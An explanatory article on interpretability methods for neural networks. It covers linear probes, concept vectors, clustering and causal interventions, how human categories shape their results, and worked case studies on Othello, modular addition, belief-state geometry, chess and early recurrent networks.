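# Finding a neural network's own categories without assuming human ones

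## Where human categories enter a probe

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of steps called layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. So nobody decides in advance which inputs the network will treat as alike halfway through its computation, and people have to examine the trained network to find out.

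Most studies of a neural network's internals start with a human category, meaning a grouping from human perception, language or scholarship, such as "noun", "animal" or "red". They then test whether the network's internal numbers separate the category's members from everything else. A smaller body of research tries to recover network categories, which are groupings of inputs that the network's own internal arrangement makes, whether or not any language has a name for them. This is difficult because human categories enter a method at several points, and removing them at one point doesn't remove them at the others.

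### Activations and linear probes

For each input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. A list of 500 numbers marks a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the arrangement of the points for many inputs is the layer's representation. Some activations may form a cluster, meaning they lie closer to one another than to the rest. Some property of the input may also vary along a line through the space, called a direction.

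A labelled probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a category that people have defined and labelled. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the linear kind. For an activation h, the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights for each category and b one offset for each. Multiplying and adding gives a score per category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network alone. For a yes-or-no category the formula shrinks to p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe answers "yes" wherever w·h + b is positive, which amounts to placing a flat boundary through activation space, with w as the direction at right angles to it.

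Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, put that direction to further use. An analyst collects pictures of, say, striped things (30 images from a search engine can be enough), adds a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector at right angles to the boundary is the concept activation vector, v. The analyst then measures how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a tiny step along v:

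S = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activation) · v

The share of zebra photographs for which S is positive measures how much "striped" matters to "zebra". Kim and colleagues pointed out that a randomly chosen set of images also yields a vector. As a safeguard, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, against different random images and rejected any concept whose scores did not differ reliably from one half.

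*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes linear probes as among the simplest and most widely used ways to extract concepts from language models.

### What high accuracy shows

If a linear probe does well on inputs outside its training set, this shows only that the layer holds enough information to sort those inputs with a flat boundary. Alain and Bengio found that their probes' error in ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.31 near the output. Later layers can't add information about the image that earlier layers lacked, so the error fell because they made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

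A probe can find information that training did not put in the network. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The probe may also do the learning itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check for this by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and trained the same probe to predict them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while more flexible ones often score well on both sets of labels, so researchers can learn little about the network from them.

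Even a careful probe can recover something that the network had no reason to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer, and then probed for tense. On one network the probe reached 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors it dropped to about 63%, again nearly the same whether or not the training data varied in tense. In an artificial version of the task, they inserted the letter c at random in half of the strings, and a probe could still detect it well above chance.

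### Four places where people decide

The most obvious human contribution to a probe is the labels. Belinkov notes that a probing study must choose its property in advance, so it depends on existing annotated data, often in English, and on properties that researchers already think are relevant. Even a successful probe for "noun" cannot reveal a category that no one has thought of.

People also choose the stimuli. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors separated their concepts reasonably well in both collections, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The researchers suspect that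 differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Many boundaries can separate the same points in a high-dimensional space, so the result does not prove that the network has two concepts of "dog", but it does show that the "dog direction" a probe finds depends partly on which photographs people chose.

Researchers also choose what shape of structure to look for. A linear probe can only find a direction, and a clustering program will return clusters whether or not the points clump. A third option is to fit a curve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, use the circle for arithmetic on days, and represent time continuously along it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the weekdays in *Spokes,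 not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They found the circle, but when they moved an early-layer activation around it at constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Activations from mentions of weekdays in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between days either. These results fit seven separate states on a circle better than a continuous ring, and the continuity had come from the curve that researchers chose to fit.

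Methods that don't use labels also have built-in assumptions of this sort. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows this for sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct activations from a few learned directions at a time. Each design has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged and can miss concepts that are arranged differently.

Finally, human categories enter through the names researchers give to vectors and neurons. Kim and colleagues used a vector built from pictures labelled "CEO" to rank photographs of stripes, and pinstripes ranked highest. The vector may reflect suits and ties as much as CEOs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a method for naming single neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the photograph collection used. One neuron was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

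A method can remove one of these choices and keep the rest. Clustering the activations of a language model such as BERT needs no labels, but an analyst still chooses the sentences, the distance measure and usually the number of clusters, then reads each cluster to name it. The probing study *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used 17 human-labelled snake classes for its "snakes" concept, but for a second concept it used the images that most strongly activated certain neurons in another network. People still influenced that selection, because earlier researchers had singled out those neurons and named them "high-low frequency" detectors, and the images came from ImageNet, a collection that people assembled.

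### Four animals

A toy case makes the point about hidden assumptions exact. Imagine a layer whose activations have only two numbers, and four inputs:

- dolphin (3, 0.2)
- shark (3, -0.2)
- cow (-3, 0.2)
- lizard (-3, -0.2)

A probe for "mammal" with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 reads the second number and ignores the first. It answers "yes" for dolphin and cow, "no" for shark and lizard, and makes no mistakes. (With four points this is cheap. There are seven ways to divide the animals into two groups, and a linear probe can fit six of them perfectly. Only dolphin and lizard against shark and cow defeats it.)

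A standard clustering method, run without the label, splits the points into the two groups that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its group's centre. Splitting them into sea and land gives a total of 0.16, and splitting them into mammals and non-mammals gives 36, so the method returns sea and land. The mammal distinction, which the probe found without error, accounts for 0.4% of the variance in the data.

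Multiplying the second number by 20 throughout turns dolphin into (3, 4) and shark into (3, -4). The squared distances to the cluster centres now total 64 for the sea-land split and still 36 for the mammal split, so the clustering follows "mammal". Any factor above 15 has this effect. At exactly 15 the two splits tie, and the result can depend on where the program starts. Dividing the next layer's weight on the second number by 20 would keep the network's behaviour exactly the same, even though the clusters have changed. Clustering by distance relies on the assumption that whatever varies most matters most, and that assumption determined the category here, as the label did for the probe.

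A dissimilarity matrix, a table of the distances between the representations of every pair of stimuli, shows the same change. Each cell gives the distance before and after the rescaling:

| | dolphin | shark | cow | lizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dolphin** | 0 | 0.4 → 8 | 6 → 6 | 6.01 → 10 |
| **shark** | 0.4 → 8 | 0 | 6.01 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
| **cow** | 6 → 6 | 6.01 → 10 | 0 | 0.4 → 8 |
| **lizard** | 6.01 → 10 | 6 → 6 | 0.4 → 8 | 0 |

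These tables let researchers compare two systems whose individual numbers do not correspond, such as a network and a brain, because the distances can still match. But the tables are still sensitive to scale.

Trained networks behave like the toy example. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, and got both right on new data. In its second-to-last layer, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. Plotted along the axes of greatest variance, the activations formed clear clusters by the simple property and showed no clear trace of the complicated one. The researchers also compared networks by the pattern of distances between their activations. By this measure, the network looked much like one trained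 on the simple property alone and very unlike one trained on the complicated property alone, although it computed both.

### Two opposite mistakes

Someone who sees the perfect "mammal" probe may conclude that the network has our concept of a mammal, while someone who sees only the sea-land clusters may conclude that it has failed to learn how animals divide. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) names both errors. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human qualities to a system without justification. Anthropocentric bias is judging a system by human standards without justifying those standards, and refusing to allow that it might be competent in a different way from us. One form of anthropocentric bias, called mechanistic chauvinism, is treating any departure from how humans solve a problem as a sign that the solution is not general.

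They write about the abilities of language models rather than categories in activations, but the distinction and their advice apply to both. They accept starting from human abilities as a search template, as long as an ability doesn't have to match the template to count as one. They also warn that researchers can decode something from a network even if it contributes little to what the network does, which invites the anthropomorphic mistake.

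### Three questions for any method

In the toy case, the probe finds "mammal" only after someone supplies the label. Sea and land appear without labels, on the original scale.

A category is stable if it reappears when somebody changes the arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the sample of inputs or the units of measurement. Sea and land are not stable categories, because a change of scale that need not affect the network's output replaces them with another split.

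Neither the probe nor the clusters can show whether the network uses the pattern they find for the four animals. The usual test is to intervene, which means changing an activation on purpose to see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers may erase a direction (ablation), push an activation along one (steering), or copy activations from one run of the network into another (patching). Lampinen and colleagues combine two of the requirements into a working standard. They treat a pattern as a representation of something if one can reliably decode it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

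Information that a probe can read may matter little to a network's performance. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but erasing the directions they found barely changed performance. Blocking the network's link back to the bracket it must close next cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. Further interventions suggested that the erased directions still play some part in setting up that link.

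*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision networks that count objects. Changing certain middle-layer activations altered the network's answer, even though a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations did not alter the answer. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) holds that a property must at least be decodable before it can play a causal role, which looks doubtful for linear probes given the middle-layer result.

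One weakness of interventions is that an experimenter can push an activation to a place where no ordinary input would put it. Gupta and colleagues encountered this problem with the weekday circle. Moving an activation halfway from Wednesday towards Thursday had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted for a train, even though the midpoint might seem to mean "late on Wednesday". A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle, derived from the actual difference between activations for early and late hours, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

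## Small networks whose correct description is known

When a probe fails to find a category in a large network, researchers can't tell whether the network lacks the category or the probe missed it. Some avoid this problem by training small networks on tasks with a known solution, such as simple arithmetic or a board game with fixed rules. They can then work out what the network has to keep track of and compare that with what a probe finds.

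### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change the colour of discs several squares away.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The input was a list of squares, such as "D3, E3", without a board, colours or rules. The network's task was to predict a legal next move, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the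 error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not memorised whole games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Using a small neural network as the probe, which allows curved boundaries, cut the error to 1.7% on the trained network but only to about 25% on the random one. The team concluded that the trained network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

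In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let t be +1 when black is to move and -1 when white is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and -1 for an opponent's disc. Let c be +1 for a black disc and -1 for a white one. Colour is then ownership times turn, c = m × t:

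| Disc | Player to move | m | t | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| black | white | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| white | white | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| white | black | -1 | +1 | -1 |

Suppose a layer holds m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe for "black" computes w₁m + w₂t + b and classifies a row as black when the result is positive. Its scores for the two black rows sum to 2b, as do its scores for the two white rows. Classifying every row correctly would therefore require 2b to be both positive and negative. This is the same layout as dolphin and lizard against shark and cow, the one split of the four animals that a linear probe could not make.

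If the four rows are equally common, ordinary training drives both weights to zero and the probe guesses. This roughly accounts for the 75% accuracy. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc is right about 75% of the time.

Each disc's colour could still be recovered from the network by multiplying its ownership by t. On black's turns t is +1, so colour and ownership are the same and a linear probe could read either. The same probe would give every disc the wrong colour on white's turns. The neural probe of Li and colleagues could do the multiplication itself, so it succeeded without revealing how the network represented the information.

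Both teams confirmed by intervention that the network uses what they had found. Li and colleagues adjusted activations until their probe's output matched a board with one disc changed. Nanda and colleagues only added the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mismatches was 2.72 without intervention, 0.10 after adding a direction, and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method.

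Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". But "mine" and "yours" are also human categories, and somebody had to think of them. They are easy to guess in hindsight, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players once each disc is described as the player's own or the opponent's.

Later work also supports the view that language models trained on Othello represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that they matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned similar board features.

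Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the linear probe's 192 directions, one for each pairing of the 64 squares with "mine", "yours" or "empty", are separate. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content. It turns the activation into a matrix B and scores each pairing as rᵀBf. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 trained parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, and Lee and colleagues could recover the linear probes' directions from its parts. Interventions on B changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. A list of the 192 directions is correct but doesn't show that "D3 is mine" and "D3 is yours" concern the same square.

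### Modular addition: numbers as angles

In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, as on a clock face. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and after long training it answered nearly all the others correctly.

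The researchers found that this network represents numbers as points on circles. Someone studying it might instead have probed for large against small, or odd against even. For each frequency k that it uses, the network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

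It then adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c it computes a score, cos(w(a+b-c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

A smaller case is easier to follow. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and a frequency of 1, so that each step is 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine -0.22 and sine -0.97. The number 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine -0.90 and sine -0.43. The identities give

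cosine: (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) ≈ -0.22

sine: (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) ≈ 0.97

That is the point at 102.9 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The scores for all seven answers, with a second frequency added, are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | -0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | -0.90 | -0.22 | 1.00 | -0.22 | -0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
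| Total | -1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | -1.12 | -0.28 | -0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score lower at the other. This second frequency matters much more with 113 numbers, because at any single frequency the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

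A layer that held only the five circles would identify every number exactly, but a linear probe for a number's size could explain only about 0.6% of the variation in size, and a probe for whether it is odd or even about 1.3%. Both figures are low because a steady rise and a strict alternation correlate only weakly with waves at those five frequencies.

Interventions are part of the evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss (the error measure that training reduces) rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. Erasing the ten directions for the five sines and five cosines from the layer before the output made the network perform worse than guessing.

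Even here, a formula that fits well can be the wrong one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two methods that earlier researchers named "clock" and "pizza". The clock adds the angles, as above. The pizza adds the two points, which gives a point at half the total angle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the modulo 7 example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both make 2, but the distances are 1.80 and 0.45. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formula for either method explains 81% of the variation in an artificial example of the other. The methods differ in whether the score for the correct answer changes with the gap between the inputs. All the networks in that study scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure that gave 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network in earlier work.

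*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the particular frequencies to the random starting weights, so they can differ between training runs and are not stable categories. The circular arrangement is more robust. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products of sines and cosines in a network that answers by generating an image of the sum, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes reports of similar wave patterns in large language models doing arithmetic.

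### Belief states: a shape predicted in advance

Nanda and colleagues discovered the circles by examining a trained network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues instead used a theory of the training data to predict an arrangement of activations, and then looked for it.

Their data came from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. The best possible predictor keeps a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state. After a symbol x, it updates the belief η by the rule

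η' = ηT / (ηT·1)

where the entry of T in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of one third. If the first digit is 0, it came either from the state that always emits 0 or from the random state, which emits 0 half the time. The next digit is therefore 1 with probability two thirds and 0 with probability one third. If it is 1, the digit after it must be the random one. An observer who saw 1 and then 0 would also consider 0 and 1 equally likely next. The two observers' beliefs still differ, because the digit after next is certain to be 0 following 0, 1 but has only a one-quarter chance of being 0 following 1, 0.

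With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on symbols from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-number final activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to only 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%, and when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A probe for the process's current hidden state would have identified only the most likely state.

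A second process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The researchers found the predicted arrangement when they joined the activations of all the layers into one list, but not in any single layer. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) but poorly matched differences in the next-symbol forecast (0.31).

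The result can also depend on where in a layer researchers look. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that the final activations of a network trained on Mess3 matched the fractal the theory describes, but activations partway through the network formed a different fractal. Someone who had examined only the earlier activations might have rejected the theory, even though it was right about the output.

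This method uses categories derived from the data instead of human ones, but it still needs a label for every input, and it assumes a linear map. The theory does not guarantee that such a map exists. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without a linear arrangement of beliefs. They did not test by intervention whether their own networks use the beliefs.

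### A chess network with no answer key

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a much larger network, with 18 layers and 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Accuracy in detecting the concepts reached about 85% in the early layers and was typically 50% to 65% by layer 15. They concluded that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, drift towards "alien representations".

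The concepts may be gone, since a layer near the output has to carry only the information needed to choose a move, and the two-bit network had no full belief state in its final layer. But a concept could also have survived elsewhere in the same layer, because two of the three probes used only one of the sequence's 79 positions, the one from which the network scores the move. The third probe used all 79 and its performance also declined, but it did too poorly even on standard chess (57% to 67%) to show whether the concepts were gone. Human concepts also don't always fade with depth. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a finding that in AlphaZero, another chess program, the concept of the bishop pair was clearest in the middle to late layers.

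The probes may also be too weak, and the formulas that Lomasov and colleagues give show that at least one was. Their neural probe can compute exactly the same function as their logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, if it puts all its weight on the scoring position and sets its offsets high enough that its one nonlinear step has no effect. Yet on standard chess it scored 12 to 17 points lower than logistic regression on every concept, so the fitting failed to extract information that was in the activations. A likely cause is a shortage of examples. The standard collection has 1,500 positions, and each activation has 1,024 numbers, whereas Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for their Othello probe.

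The 85% score comes from a method that looks for a direction along which a position with the concept ranks above one without it. If its accuracy counts correctly ordered pairs, as the formula suggests, it isn't comparable with the accuracy of sorting single positions. Under the standard assumption of bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a direction that sorts 77% of single positions correctly will order 85% of pairs correctly. Accuracy also falls with depth under logistic regression, so the decline is not an artefact of the ranking method.

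The network may instead hold the concepts in another form. Work on Othello shows that poor probe results can be misleading. A linear probe for colour stayed near 75% at almost every layer of a network that held the whole board, because the labels ignored whose turn it was. Lomasov and colleagues did not try relabelling the concepts to account for whose turn it was, or combining several layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) extracted features from a strong chess network without concept labels and checked them with rule-based tests and human players. This approach could be used to look for other forms.

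So the decline shows that these concepts become harder for simple probes to read at the scoring position, but the network may still represent them. The early-layer results, in contrast, may overstate what the network learned, because those layers are close to the raw description of the board. Without running the same probes on a random network, we can't tell how much of the 85% is due to training. Lomasov and colleagues also report no intervention, so their results leave open whether the network uses any of the six concepts at any depth.

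They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, and accuracy fell again. For knight outposts, logistic regression dropped from 79.60% to 67.92%. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a reason to be cautious about such comparisons. In small transformers that pooled the results of simulated studies, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the kind of data changed, but the highest score the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The networks recovered 78% of the range between the score available from simple inputs and that ceiling before the change, and 82% after it. Nobody has calculated such a ceiling for the chess concepts. A lower ceiling could not explain the decline from layer to layer, however, because every layer receives the same positions.

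### From small networks to large ones

For Othello, addition and Mess3, researchers could calculate the right answer for every input, so they could tell that a probe with 75% accuracy had missed something. No comparable calculation exists for a large language model. Shai and colleagues expect that beliefs about ordinary text would need more dimensions than a layer has, so a network would have to compress them. Nobody knows which distinctions it would keep.

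A correct description can also be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of Othello games, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Changing the directions that represent the board still changed the network's predictions, so they suggest that it uses both the board and simpler methods to find legal moves. They could detect this only because they knew the correct board and the legal moves at every step. *MetaOthello* (2026) comes closer to a language model's situation by training on several sets of rules, under which the same moves lead to different boards.

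Researchers can also hide a known structure in realistic data. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a language model wrote documents while researchers pushed its activations through eight hidden states arranged in a ring. A linear map could read the correct beliefs about those states from a second model trained on the documents. A control model that had seen the eight states just as often came within about 0.08 of the second model's R². The study attributes this small gap to the second model having learned which states follow which, so most of the score reflects the simpler ability to recognise the current state.

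*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that a model may predict well from the last few symbols alone, without tracking a belief. Any finding that a model tracks beliefs has to rule out this explanation.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for such structure in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Levinson grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. After checking the method on a small network with known beliefs, Levinson found 13 candidates in Gemma. Features can fill such a shape by accident, so Levinson also tested whether position within the shape predicted anything that no single feature did. Position had a clear advantage near the corners in three candidates and in the interior in four.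 Levinson calls this preliminary evidence. Gemma's training text has no known hidden states to compare with the 13 shapes, so the result can't be confirmed the way it could on the small network.

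## Clusters and weakly labelled probes in language models

Researchers looking for a language model's own categories in ordinary text have no known set of correct categories to check against. Some group the model's activations without using labels. Others give a probe a single coarse label and let it form finer groups. The earliest work of this kind used an artificial language, so the correct categories were known.

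### Elman's tree of words

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words. The network read one word at a time and carried its previous activation forward. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary was encoded as a list of 31 numbers, with a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the encoding did not make "cat" any more like "mouse" than like "smash". After training, Elman recorded the network's 150-number activation each time a word appeared in context, averaged the activations for each word, and ran a hierarchical clustering program on the 29 averages. The program joins the closest items first, then joins the resulting groups, until all the words form one tree.

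The tree's two main branches were nouns and verbs. The verbs divided by whether they require a direct object, allow one, or never take one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

The network's only information about the words was their order, and Elman had built the classes into that order himself. His sentence generator filled templates such as "human, verb of eating, food" with words from 13 categories that he had written. Dragons and monsters formed a group apart from cats and mice because, in his templates, dragons and monsters could smash plates and eat people. The clustering recovered human categories without labels, but the language contained little other structure to find.

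Averaging can also produce such a tree without any learning, a warning Elman credits to Tony Plate. The activation for a word depends partly on the words before it, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their averages will be similar even in a network that has learned nothing. To check this, Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual activations. The tree was the same, and no occurrence of a word was placed in another word's branch.

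This check doesn't fully resolve the worry, because each activation also depends on the preceding words. In another test, Elman replaced "man" everywhere with "zog", a word the network had never seen, and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so its position must have come from the words before it. Clustering the activations of an untrained network would show how much training adds.

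Clusters can be finer than the categories in a correct description of the data. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same kind of network on strings of letters from a small grammar. The grammar is a diagram of numbered nodes, and the current node determines which letters may come next. The activations clustered by node, and each cluster divided again by the route taken to the node. At node 5, for example, strings ending in VV, PS, XS and SXS formed separate groups. A probe trained to predict the node number would have succeeded without revealing these groups.

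### A probe with 32 unnamed classes

In natural language, clustering tends to pick out whatever is most prominent, such as a word's identity or sense. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) wanted to direct the search towards one part of language without naming the categories within it. They called their method latent subclass learning and applied it to ELMo and BERT, two early language models that represent each word in the context of its sentence.

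One of their tasks was to decide whether a phrase is a named entity, a class that includes people, places, organisations, dates and quantities. The training labels say only "yes" or "no". An ordinary linear probe would compute σ(w·x), where x holds the numbers for the phrase. Theirs computes

P(yes) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢ·x))

where i runs over 32 classes with no names, and each class has its own row of weights Wᵢ. If S stands for the sum of the exponentials, the formula simplifies to S/(1 + S). Suppose there were only three classes and a phrase scored 2, -1 and -3. The exponentials are 7.39, 0.37 and 0.05, so S is 7.81 and the probability of "yes" is 0.89. The first class contributes 95% of the sum, so the probe assigns the phrase to it. A single high score is enough for a "yes", which lets each row specialise in a different kind of phrase.

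The formula doesn't prevent the probe from putting every phrase in the same class. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms based on entropy, H, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and reaches its maximum, log 32, when all 32 classes are equally likely:

- batch term: log 32 - H(average of the phrases' class probabilities)
- instance term: average of H(each phrase's class probabilities)

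Training makes both terms small. The first pushes the probe to use many classes, and the second pushes it to choose one class for each phrase. With two phrases and two classes, where the maximum entropy is log 2 or 0.69, the terms work out as follows:

| Phrase A | Phrase B | Batch term | Instance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| half class 1, half class 2 | half class 1, half class 2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| class 1 | class 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
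| class 1 | class 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both terms are zero only in the last row, where the phrases get different and definite classes. The researchers gave both terms a weight of 1.5. With equal weights, the terms together reward the probe for making the class as informative as possible about the phrase.

The probe needed both terms on named entities in BERT. With the batch term alone, it spread the average phrase over about 31 of the 32 classes. With the instance term alone, it put everything in one class. With both, it used the equivalent of seven equally common classes and assigned each phrase to one class with near certainty. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no question was then 88%, down from 96% with neither term. Human labels influenced this balance, because Michael and colleagues chose the weights that agreed best with existing annotations in preliminary runs on two of the tasks.

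They then compared the classes with the human categories. Their score, a form of F1, is high when a category's members fall into few classes and those classes contain little else. A perfect match scores 1.

| Human category | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| People | .48 | .81 |
| Dates | .70 | .38 |
| Organisations | .54 | .35 |
| Percentages | .60 | .28 |
| Events | .03 | .02 |
| Laws | .02 | .01 |
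| Languages | .01 | .01 |

ELMo separates people clearly, while BERT groups them with places and nationalities. Both models also treat numbers differently from the annotation scheme, which distinguishes cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"). Both group small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and separate them from larger cardinals.

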